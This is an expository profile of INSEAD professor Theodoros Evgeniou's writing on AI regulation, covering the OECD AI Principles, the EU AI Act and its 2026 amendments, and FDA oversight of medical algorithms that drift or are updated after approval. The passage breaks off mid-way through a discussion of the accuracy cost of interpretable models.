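# Theodoros Evgeniou on AI governance, the EU AI Act and the OECD AI Principles

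## Who Theodoros Evgeniou is, and the rules under discussion

Theodoros (Theos) Evgeniou is a machine-learning researcher and a professor at INSEAD, an international business school with a campus in Fontainebleau, France. Since 2019 he has written, nearly always with co-authors, about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence and how companies should prepare. The rules discussed here are chiefly the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the principles in 2019 as non-binding standards. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, bans some uses, sets duties for high-risk ones and adds rules for general-purpose models.

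### Career

Evgeniou trained as an engineer and mathematician. His CV on the website of the Athens University of Economics and Business lists four degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The last, in 2000, was a doctorate with research in machine learning under Tomaso Poggio and a minor in political science. He joined INSEAD in 2001, became a full professor there in 2013, and became a visiting professor at the Athens university in 2023. Many of his early papers concern statistical learning theory, the study of how well a model fitted to one set of data will perform on new data. Others apply such methods to marketing, forecasting and finance.

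Evgeniou had been at INSEAD for 18 years when his first journal paper on regulation appeared in *Science* in December 2019. It dealt with medical algorithms that change after approval. Two of his co-authors, Glenn Cohen and Sara Gerke, are legal scholars, and much of the legal analysis is presumably theirs.

Evgeniou became an adviser to the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, in 2020, and was an academic partner on AI for the World Economic Forum in 2021 and 2022. He also directs an INSEAD executive programme on transforming businesses with AI. So some of the managers who read his articles also buy the courses and the advice.

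### What an OECD network expert does

The CV dates Evgeniou's membership of the OECD Network of Experts on AI from 2020, the year the network first met. The title sounds weightier than the job. Under the terms of reference that the OECD (2024) issued for participants, the network is advisory and its members are unpaid volunteers. Its expert groups are not official OECD bodies, make no official decisions and issue no guidance on the organisation's behalf. Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and the OECD asks for roughly two and a half hours a month as a minimum. Members must report any conflict of interest, real or apparent, and may then withdraw from the discussion concerned. (The terms of 2020 may have differed.)

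Members of the network do not represent the OECD, and Evgeniou's OECD profile carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. An article by Evgeniou and co-authors therefore does not indicate the OECD's position, even where the byline mentions the network.

Evgeniou is probably no longer a member, though the evidence is thin. His CV, from about 2023, gives no end date, and his OECD profile, still online in June 2026, lists him as a current member. But the profile also lists him as a current World Economic Forum partner, a role that ended in 2022, so nobody seems to have updated it for years. An older biography on INSEAD Knowledge, the school's site for faculty articles, describes the OECD membership in the present tense and uses "has been" only for the finished Forum role. The school's newer biography and Fortune Greece use "has been" for both. The change suggests that the membership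 has lapsed, but "has been" can also describe a membership that continues.

In June 2024 the executive council of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, approved a plan to merge the OECD network with GPAI's own experts. Under the plan (GPAI, 2024), the secretariat would contact everyone in both groups, and participation in the new community would have no time limit. The two organisations joined forces that July, and OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now puts the combined community at over 500 specialists. Evgeniou appears to have made no public statement about leaving the old network or joining the new community.

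### The commercial interest

Evgeniou's role at Tremau is the one most relevant to a reader of the policy texts. BeBeez reported that he founded the company in 2021 with Louis-Victor de Franssu, Pal Boza and Jean-Eudes Leroy, and his CV lists him as its chief innovation officer. Tremau sells software and advice to online platforms. It says in *About Us* that it aims to build technology "to untangle regulations and streamline processes". Its main product, Nima, helps platforms moderate content and comply with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. Tremau reported raising €3 million for Nima in *Announcing 3M added funding to keep building Nima, our intelligent moderation platform* (2025).

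Evgeniou thus has a financial stake in the subject of the articles, because demanding digital rules bring Tremau customers. It is hard to tell how large the stake is. The laws most relevant to Tremau's product are about platforms, not AI as such, and the papers on medical algorithms began before the company existed. But Fortune Greece describes Tremau more broadly, as a governance, risk and compliance company "for digital regulations", and names a second company that Evgeniou co-founded, NoeSysAI, which does AI strategy consulting. Boza, the Tremau co-founder, also wrote a working paper with Evgeniou on how companies can put AI principles into practice. This financial interest does not count against the arguments themselves.

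### The OECD AI Principles

The principles predate Evgeniou's OECD role. An earlier group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and academia did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD (2024) recommendation. OECD countries adopted the text in May 2019, and G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from it a month later. Evgeniou's CV lists no role in drafting the OECD principles. The network he joined in 2020 had the later task of helping put them into practice.

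Five of the principles are about values. Slides by the OECD (2022) give them in their 2019 wording:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** AI should benefit people and the planet.
- **Human-centred values and fairness:** those who build and use AI should respect human rights and treat people fairly.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand and challenge its results.
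- **Robustness, security and safety:** systems should work reliably and safely throughout their use.
- **Accountability:** the organisations and people behind a system should answer for how it works.

The OECD also makes recommendations to governments, which include preparing workers for change and co-operating across borders. According to its own timeline, the OECD revised the text in 2024 to take account of new technology and policy. The second principle now mentions the rule of law, democratic values and privacy.

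Nobody can fine a company for breaking an OECD principle. As JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains, an OECD recommendation is a political commitment, and governments that adhere to it are expected to try to carry it out. That makes agreement easy, and 46 countries and the EU now belong to the partnership that builds on the principles. The drawback is that the principles are vague. They apply "robustness" equally to a film recommender and a tumour detector, without settling how much testing either needs or who should check.

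### Risk-based regulation and the EU AI Act

The EU answers that question with risk-based regulation, in which rules get stricter as the harm that a use of a technology could cause increases. The rules depend mainly on the use rather than the technique. A company that uses a language model to filter spam has next to no duties under the Act, but it has many if it uses the same model to rank job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk.

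- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans the practice outright. Social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits, is one example.
- **High risk:** the Act permits the use but attaches duties on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters belongs here.
- **Limited risk:** the main duty is openness. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.
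- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds no specific duties. Spam filters are the usual example.

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. The second is when the system is a safety component of certain products regulated under product safety law, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Much medical software falls into the second case, so the subject Evgeniou and his co-authors started with in 2019 now falls under both the Act and the EU's medical device rules.

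The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its draft sorted AI by use, but a model that can write code, draft contracts and give medical advice has no single use. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide by its research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Act ties the term to what a model can do and how widely it spreads, whereas systemic risk ordinarily means the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads and endangers the whole.

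Companies seem to like the risk-based approach better in principle than in practice. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The companies generally supported the approach but had trouble working out whether their own products were high-risk, and several participants doubted that fixed categories could work when harm depends so much on context. The sample is small and the German AI Association supported the study, but the complaint about context is still hard to dismiss, and the study did not rely on companies alone.

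### The Digital Omnibus and the duties in force in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages until August 2027. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI part of the package delayed that timetable. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, a few days before the high-risk duties would have started.

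The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They wrote that technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures were all late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching duties, so without standards each company has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate accuracy means.

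The amended timetable runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
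| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In early December 2026, the bans, the general-purpose rules and the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk duties do not. The ninth ban, which took effect only days ago, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The other December change requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial if the systems were already on sale before August. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the extra time applied only to this marking duty, not to chatbot disclosure or the labelling of deepfakes.

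If a high-risk system is already in use when the Act's duties for such systems begin, those duties will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A hospital supplier that sells a diagnostic product before August 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years if it doesn't significantly change the design.

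Besides moving the dates, the Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI which only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one. It also softens the duty to train staff in AI and lets the Commission switch off requirements that duplicate equally strict product rules. The four risk levels remain, and companies still face the high-risk duties, only later. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which is a little harsh, and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers missed the chance to fix this.

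### The main texts

These are the principal writings on regulation and governance, with Evgeniou's co-authors.

- **December 2019:** *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*), with Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen.
- **April 2020:** *The need for a system view...*, on regulating medical software that uses AI (*npj Digital Medicine*), with Gerke, Babic and Cohen.
- **July 2020:** *The European Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (*Lancet Digital Health*), with Cohen, Gerke and Timo Minssen.
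- **January 2021:** *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails* (*Harvard Business Review*), with Babic, Cohen and Gerke.
- **July 2021:** *Beware Explanations from Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (*Science*), with Babic, Cohen and Gerke.
- **September 2021:** *AI Regulation Is Coming* (*Harvard Business Review*), with François Candelon, Rodolphe Charme di Carlo and Midas De Bondt.
- **2023:** *Without Shared Values and Goals, Tech Regulations Won't Work* (INSEAD Knowledge), with Ludo Van der Heyden.
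- **2023:** *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI* (INSEAD Knowledge), with J. Dunn and A. Hunsberger.
- **2023:** *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (INSEAD Knowledge), with Candelon, D. Martinez, P. Nathanial and Van der Heyden.
- **2023:** *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* (INSEAD Knowledge), with Y. Lechelle and Van der Heyden.

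## 2019 to early 2021: regulating medical algorithms that change after approval

### The update problem

In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States, published a discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. All such software the FDA had authorized until then used locked algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. Adaptive algorithms can change as hospitals apply them to new data, and the FDA was still working out how to regulate them.

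A product whose algorithm changed would probably need another FDA review. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this gave makers good reasons not to update their products. A review takes money and effort. Proposing an update also amounts to admitting a weakness in the product already on sale, which is awkward if the FDA then refuses the update or takes a long time to decide.

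*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "update problem" for a choice regulators face once they have found an algorithm safe and effective. They can authorise only the version they tested, but patients then lose much of the benefit of machine learning. They can instead let the algorithm go on learning, but doctors may then end up using a version that nobody has reviewed. Drugs and ordinary devices rarely pose this problem, because they don't learn.

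Babic was then an assistant professor of decision sciences at INSEAD. Babic and colleagues state that all four authors, including Evgeniou, contributed equally to the analysis and drafting, so it would be wrong to credit any one argument to Evgeniou.

In 2019 the FDA itself proposed a "predetermined change control plan". In its first application, a maker would describe the changes it expected to make later and how it would control them. The FDA would review the plan along with the product.

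### Why a locked algorithm can still get worse

In their manuscript, Babic and colleagues argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms, and the FDA's approach to it, "miss the central risks". Locking an algorithm keeps its code from changing, but the patients, scanners and treatments that its accuracy depends on can still change. They named concept drift, covariate shift and instability as three sources of trouble.

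The first two are standard terms in statistics. A model learns from past cases how a patient's data, *x*, relate to an outcome, *y*, such as whether the patient has a disease. Concept drift is a change in that relationship, written P(*y* | *x*). For example, a blood result that used to indicate danger may no longer do so after a new treatment is introduced. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients, P(*x*), while the relationship stays the same, which can happen when a hospital starts to serve an older population.

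Instability is a different fault, in which a small difference in a patient's data or in the training data produces a large difference in the output. Two nearly identical patients may then get opposite recommendations. This is presumably why the authors wanted regulators to check whether an algorithm treats similar patients similarly, as well as whether it is reliable overall on new data.

Covariate shift is the easiest to show with numbers. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that a locked model is right for 95% of patients in group A and 75% of patients in group B. At the hospital that tested it, 90% of patients belong to group A:

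0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%

The model then goes to a hospital where the groups are equal in size, or the first hospital's own mix changes to that:

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 75% = 85%

The code has not changed, and the model is as accurate for each group as it was before, but it now gets 150 of every 1,000 patients wrong instead of 70. A regulator who had looked only at the 93% average would have had no warning of this increase.

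The weakness in group B was there from the start, though, and a regulator who asked for results by group would have seen it before approval. Better testing can therefore deal with part of the problem, but not with concept drift, because that change happens after the test.

In New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives*, two hospital researchers described an algorithm at their hospital that picked out the sickest cancer patients so that doctors could talk to them about end-of-life care. During the pandemic, it was 30% less likely to identify such a patient correctly. The pandemic may have changed both the mix of patients and the meaning of their records, and one overall figure cannot separate the two effects.

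Like Babic and his co-authors, the American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body, saw gaps in the FDA's paper. In June 2019 it told the agency that users would have no practical way of knowing whether a device suited their own patients, according to Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*.

### Continuous monitoring

Babic and colleagues proposed continuous monitoring, which means checking how a system performs throughout its use and not only before it goes on sale. They wanted regulators to put less weight on plans written in advance for future changes. Such plans cover the changes a maker intends to make, which do not include concept drift or covariate shift. INSEAD's *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI* quotes their worry that subtle changes to a model or new types of data "can cause large and costly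 mistakes". They also thought that AI might one day do some of the monitoring, with systems checking one another.

Monitoring finds a fault only after doctors have used the faulty system on patients, a limit that plans do not share. It also depends on someone learning the right answer. If an algorithm reads a scan as clear and the patient has a tumour, the hospital may not find out for a year or more. When a maker deliberately updates an algorithm, a test with a pass mark set in advance can stop a bad version before it reaches anyone. The authors were right that plans cannot cover changes in the world around a model, but that is a weaker argument against using plans for deliberate updates. They asked only for less emphasis on plans, not for their abolition.

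### The system view

In April 2020 the same four authors went further, arguing that the FDA was used to judging products and should move towards judging systems. A regulator taking this system view considers an AI product together with the people, procedures and incentives around it. Gerke and colleagues expected medical AI to differ more between testing and clinical use than drugs do, because its results depend on staffing, training, workflow and how well a hospital manages its data.

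Their best evidence comes from mammography. In the early 2000s, the US agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid offered financial incentives to use computer-aided detection, software that helps doctors find cancer on breast X-rays. A later study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that doctors performed no better with the software, and in some ways worse. Gerke and her co-authors attribute this to how the doctors interacted with it. That is plausible, though weak software would also explain the result.

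They also cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and teams with more computing power. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good process for working with the machine matters more than the player's strength, but a chess tournament provides little evidence about hospitals.

The more useful example, which the authors took from the FDA's discussion paper, is a program that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alert when the patient's condition starts to become unstable. The maker retrains it on more data. The new version catches as many cases as the old one and gives false alarms at the same rate, but it can sound the alert 15 minutes before the instability starts.

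Gerke and her co-authors were not sure that this change would be an improvement. A nurse who responds to the early alert may find a patient who seems fine. After this has happened several times, staff may start to doubt the alerts and ignore more of them, and the better algorithm would then protect patients less well. Gerke and her co-authors had no evidence that staff would react this way, but they argued that finding out would require testing the new version with the people who would use it, not just measuring its accuracy.

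Payment rules can also change how a product works. Suppose a regulator approves an AI system on the understanding that a doctor can always overrule it. If the patient's insurer pays only for the treatment the AI recommends, the doctor will rarely overrule it. The doctor is still allowed to, so a regulator that looks only at the product will not notice that the safeguard has stopped working.

One consequence is that more autonomous systems may be easier to regulate. If no human stood between the algorithm and the decision, a regulator could approve an update by running it on a reference set of patients. With humans involved, it also has to find out how they will respond. (The authors did not think any product was there yet. They rejected the marketing of IDx-DR, a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018, as fully autonomous.)

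Later work by philosophers supports the concern about users. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave the name "update opacity" to a problem that regular updating creates. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe it as users being unable to understand why an update changed the output for the same input. A doctor who has learned when to trust one version may have to relearn this for the next, so frequent updating has a drawback even when every update makes the algorithm more accurate.

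### The full version and the first steps

Applying the system view fully would mean approving an algorithm separately for each hospital, perhaps only for named and trained users. The regulator would consider staffing levels, how the AI fits into the hospital's routines, local insurers' payment rules and the law on medical negligence. Approval would also be provisional, because a hospital can change even if its algorithm stays locked.

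Britain has a somewhat similar system for fertility treatment. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses individual clinics to carry out mitochondrial replacement, which prevents a mother from passing on certain serious diseases, and the clinic then needs separate approval for each patient. Medical AI covers a much wider range of technologies, and the regulator would have to examine more about each hospital.

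Gerke and her co-authors concluded that the full version was not achievable because regulators lacked the expertise and resources, there were political obstacles, and human behaviour is hard to control. The FDA also holds that it does not regulate the practice of medicine, and it might need new legal powers to collect the necessary information. They added that the full version might not be desirable, because it could hold back innovation.

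They instead proposed first steps that a regulator could take. It could require makers to study how doctors and nurses react to an AI's output and to train them in its use. The FDA had already required such training for IDx-DR. The regulator could also ask for trials in the settings where hospitals would use the product. To test for instability, it could have makers retrain a model several times on different parts of the data and check whether the results hold. After approval, it could require inspections and a review of usage statistics, which might show that doctors had begun to treat more or fewer patients.

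Most of these steps are sensible, and most need no new theory of regulation. But the list is long, and the paper does not rank the steps or say which products would justify which ones, so a regulator with a limited budget would have to work that out. The paper offers hospitals a simpler approach, which is to think of themselves as "hiring" an AI tool more than buying one. A hospital would not judge a new doctor by a test taken before the first day at work.

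### Lessons for companies

Managers outside medicine face a similar choice. In its statement on the *Science* paper, INSEAD said that the lessons applied to any business that builds machine learning into its products, such as those in cars, insurance, finance and energy. The same four authors then published *When machine learning goes off the rails* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), a ten-page guide in *Harvard Business Review* to help managers handle the risks.

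In a summary for patient-safety readers, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that Babic and colleagues discuss how machine learning can create unanticipated risks and what leaders should examine before adopting it. The agency read the article as advice for health care, but the same statistical problem can arise in other fields. A bank's credit model could lose accuracy, as the model in the illustration did, if the bank began lending to a different mix of customers. A bank usually has no equivalent of the FDA to approve each version, so its managers have to decide for themselves whether to lock the model and who will monitor it.

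### What the FDA did

The FDA kept its 2019 idea. Congress wrote change control plans into law in December 2022. The agency published draft guidance for manufacturers in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same basic design. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe the plans as a way to update a device without a new application for each covered change.

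A plan has three parts. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing part must include pass marks, and the maker must not release a version that fails them. The FDA advises makers to keep the list short and specific. (The EU AI Act similarly spares systems that keep learning a new assessment for changes that the provider planned in advance.)

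Babic and his co-authors recommended nearly the opposite emphasis. The December 2024 text includes monitoring, but as one element of the plan. The FDA expects makers to watch safety and performance as they introduce changes. It asks whether they have a risk-based plan for monitoring real-world performance and, if not, why they don't need one. It also asks whether they can return devices to an earlier version. This advice is not legally binding and concerns products that makers intend to modify. A change control plan doesn't address drift in a locked product with no planned changes, which can also occur.

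The FDA has dealt with monitoring separately and more slowly. It now accepts that monitoring matters but has not settled how to do it. In a January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their use, it recommended that makers generally have a plan to "identify and respond to changes in performance" after sale, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. In April 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre still described the final version as forthcoming, MedTech Dive reported. The agency has also asked the public which measures, data and methods it should use to monitor AI devices, according to the law firm Fenwick's notice *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

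Adaptive algorithms have made less progress than the 2019 debate might suggest. The FDA says it will consider plans for software that updates itself, and it suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. But according to Healthcare Dive, AI devices on the market were still locked when the final text came out.

The FDA's approach shows some traces of the system view. The agency cites the 2020 paper in a footnote, as one of several articles that discuss its original proposal, though this does not prove influence. It also reuses the example of the patient monitor. If the maker wants to advertise that a retrained version can predict instability before it starts, it must file a new application. Gerke and her co-authors would presumably welcome this result, but the FDA's reason is that the plan did not include prediction or the methods for testing it. The agency does not mention nurses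 who stop believing the alerts, although elsewhere it asks makers to consider whether an update needs testing with users. It also recommends that makers tell users what has changed, which should reduce update opacity a little.

### Who pays, and who answers for harm

Gerke and her co-authors discuss cost mainly in connection with updates. They wrote that if regulators required makers to test each update on staff and organisations as well as on data, the extra time and expense might discourage makers from improving their products. They do not say who should pay for monitoring between updates. The FDA leaves this monitoring to makers, but much of the work is likely to fall on hospitals, which hold the patient records and learn whether a diagnosis was right. Small hospitals with an unusual mix of patients may need monitoring most and be least able to afford it.

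Leaving the job to makers has another drawback, which follows from the authors' account of why makers avoid updates. A company that reports a fall in accuracy is reporting a fault in its own product, so it has a reason not to look hard for one unless the regulator or the hospitals can check its figures.

The law is clearer about a maker that breaks its plan than about a patient who suffers harm. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA will generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can seize it or go to court to stop sales. Even a planned change avoids a further application only if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

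None of this determines who compensates a patient when the maker followed the plan, the update passed its tests and the patient still came to harm. Gerke and her co-authors list the effects of court rulings on liability among what a full system approach would have to consider, but they propose no rule. Liability is even harder to assign in cases of drift, where a product that worked when it was sold, and that the doctor used as instructed, causes harm because the patients have changed. There may be no update to blame.

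### Algorithmovigilance

Evgeniou returned to monitoring in October 2024 with *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, written with three researchers based in Paris, Alan Balendran, Mehdi Benchoufi and Philippe Ravaud. The paper's model is pharmacovigilance, the system for finding and preventing the harmful effects of drugs already on sale. The term "algorithmovigilance" comes from Peter Embi, who proposed it in 2021 for the same kind of work on medical algorithms.

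Like AI devices, drugs are approved after limited testing. Drug trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants and tend to leave out the very old, the very young and people with several illnesses, so rare side effects often come to light only later. Many AI devices are tested even less before they go on sale, and a significant number of those the FDA has authorised were never tested at more than one site. The authors want makers to evaluate AI systems again after approval, at other hospitals and at later dates, and to publish periodic safety updates as drug companies do. They also want the evaluations to cover the effect on staff and patients, a concern carried over from the system view.

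In their second proposal, Balendran and his co-authors would let patients, doctors and hospitals report an "adverse AI-system reaction", with details of the software version, the equipment and the events that led up to the error. Anyone, including the patient, can report a suspected side effect of a drug. For AI, the record is often an automatic log that shows what the software did but not what was happening in the clinic. Hospitals would need common terms for these reports, because two hospitals that describe the same fault differently may never find out that they share it.

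A report shows only that something went wrong while the AI was in use. To find out whether a drug caused a patient's symptoms, doctors can stop it and see whether the symptoms go away, then sometimes give it again. Investigators can do the equivalent for AI by reproducing the error and then removing or changing one component at a time, which may show that the scanner or the training data caused the error rather than the model. Software is easier to investigate than a drug in this respect because nobody has to expose a patient to the danger again. The last proposal is to publish the findings in a leaflet for patients, a more detailed document for doctors and a public database.

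Balendran and colleagues offer these as ideas to adapt and did not test them in a hospital. They acknowledge that AI differs from drugs in that its performance depends on more features of its surroundings, investigators need access to patients' records, and makers can update it far more easily. The last difference may be the hardest to deal with. A drug leaflet can list a side effect as "very rare" (affecting fewer than one patient in 10,000) because very large numbers of people have taken the same drug. If an algorithm is updated every month, no single version may ever be used on that many patients.

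## 2021–2022: company duties, explanations and the draft EU AI Act

### From medical devices to AI in general

In February 2020, fourteen months before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission published a white paper on AI that treated health as one of the technology's most important uses. In *The European artificial intelligence strategy*, Cohen, Evgeniou and colleagues (2020) examined how the Commission's approach would apply to medical AI. They expected difficulties with European values, European data and the update problem, and trade-offs between privacy, cybersecurity, accuracy and intellectual property. (For example, a hospital that removes details from patient records to protect privacy may end up with a less accurate model.) They thought the Commission had done good work overall, but that its approach would be harder to carry out in health care.

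The draft Act of April 2021 covered hiring and credit as well as medicine. Its requirements for high-risk systems were in Articles 9 to 15, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of health care rules. Evgeniou wrote about a wider range of subjects that year, and more of his work addressed the managers who would have to comply.

### What companies should do

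*AI Regulation Is Coming* appeared in the September–October 2021 issue of *Harvard Business Review*. Evgeniou's three co-authors all worked for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to the companies concerned. The four also wrote a newspaper op-ed that autumn. *What companies can do to prepare for AI regulations*, by Candelon, Charme di Carlo and colleagues, describes three risks: unfair outcomes, decisions that nobody can explain, and algorithms that change as they learn.

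On fairness, they want managers to understand the stakes before using AI for a decision. Managers should ask how much the outcome affects people's lives, whether people will trust software to make the decision, and whether the system can be fair in every market at an acceptable cost. They should also ask whether the company has the audits, records and monitoring that stricter laws will require. If the effects on people are serious, it may be sensible to avoid AI or to add human judgment. But the company should also consider how fair the human decision-makers are, which is easy to overlook when an algorithm is in the news for bias.

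How much people trust software is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, though. The authors themselves say that people trust software with tasks that seem mechanical, such as analysing images, and prefer human judgment on subjective ones. But an image classifier that misses tumours can still do a great deal of harm.

In the op-ed's discussion of transparency, Candelon and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which give the rules behind all of a system's outputs, from local ones, which give the reason for a single output, such as a refused loan. They use the example of MYbank, part of Alibaba's Ant Group, which approves small-business loans in under three minutes using more than 3,000 data inputs. They think it practically impossible to explain clearly how MYbank reaches a particular assessment. They conclude that requiring explanations has serious drawbacks that may not always be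 justified. A company unwilling to accept those drawbacks must either tolerate some unfair outcomes in return for better overall accuracy or do without AI.

The Apple Card case is better evidence of the trouble unexplained decisions can cause than of bias. In *With A.I., business leaders must prioritize safety over speed*, Candelon and Evgeniou (2021) describe a man who reported in November 2019 that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although both had applied with the same financial information. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple of sex discrimination, though by their account only after Apple had quietly raised wives' limits. According to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), Apple representatives had reportedly told the wife, "It's just the algorithm."

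In the op-ed, Candelon and Evgeniou advise managers to consider locking their algorithms when the stakes are high. This advice is somewhat at odds with the warning about locked algorithms in the 2019 *Science* paper. They propose creating "sentinel" roles and processes to keep every algorithm within an authorised range of risk, which they expect to be expensive. A system that learns from local data becomes a different product in each country, and one that is fair on average may be unfair in a particular place.

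Boza and Evgeniou (2021), in *Implementing Ai Principles*, had already looked at how organisations could put such advice into practice. They observed that international bodies, governments and companies had written many sets of AI principles, while work on carrying them out was more recent. They reviewed the available frameworks, processes and tools for gaps, and expected AI risk management to become a requirement in every sector, for governments as well as businesses. The op-ed names measures including audits of algorithms, impact assessments and documentation for tracing decisions. A company applying the OECD's accountability principle would presumably record which version of a system made each decision and who had approved it.

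### Whether explanations justify trust

The op-ed presents explanations as useful but expensive. A few months earlier, Evgeniou and his co-authors had questioned their usefulness in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke et al., *Science*, July 2021). The paper distinguishes interpretable AI from explainable AI. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for people to follow, so the rules a doctor reads are the ones that produced the answer.

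An explainable system has two models. An opaque one, *f*, makes the prediction. Developers then train a simpler model, *g*, to imitate *f*, and use *g* to explain *f*'s prediction to the doctor. The imitation can't be perfect, or the two models would not differ. Suppose *g* agrees with *f* on 95 of 100 patients. For the other five, the doctor gets an explanation of a prediction that *f* did not make. Even for the 95, *f* may have reached the same prediction in a different way. The doctor feels better informed without being so, which the authors call "ersatz understanding".

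They have other objections. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a quite different explanation. After a mistake, an investigator needs to know what actually caused the decision, and an approximation can mislead. Users may also build a misleading story from the reasons they get and become overconfident. Requiring explanations might exclude the most accurate models for images and genetic data, which are the hardest to approximate.

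Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators test how a device performs with its intended users, with clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. The FDA had cleared most AI devices through a route that usually requires no trial, only substantial equivalence to a product already on sale. Many doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing the trial results, and the authors think medical AI could earn trust in the same way.

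They make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital uses AI to choose which kidney patients receive dialysis, it should use an interpretable model from the start, even if it is less accurate, because the hospital owes patients a fair procedure. For a program that detects irregular heartbeats, accuracy matters more.

Their case is strongest against requiring explanations for approval. It is weaker as general advice to distrust explanations, because a trial shows how often a device is wrong but not which patient it is wrong about. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that explanations are no "silver bullet" but conclude that they remain useful.

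### How much accuracy a simpler model costs

A company that uses an interpretable model doesn't need these explanations, so it matters how much accuracy it would lose by using one. Evgeniou studied this with Sofie Goethals and David Martens of the University of Antwerp in a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Big Data*. They used 90 public datasets, all tables with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. Their simple models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions, limited to seven elements because people struggle to keep more than about seven in mind. Their opaque models were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and very large versions of the simple models. They trained the models on three-quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

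The main measure was the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the real positives it finds. They defined the "cost of comprehensibility" as a relative gap:

(F1 of best opaque model − F1 of best simple model) ÷ the higher of the two

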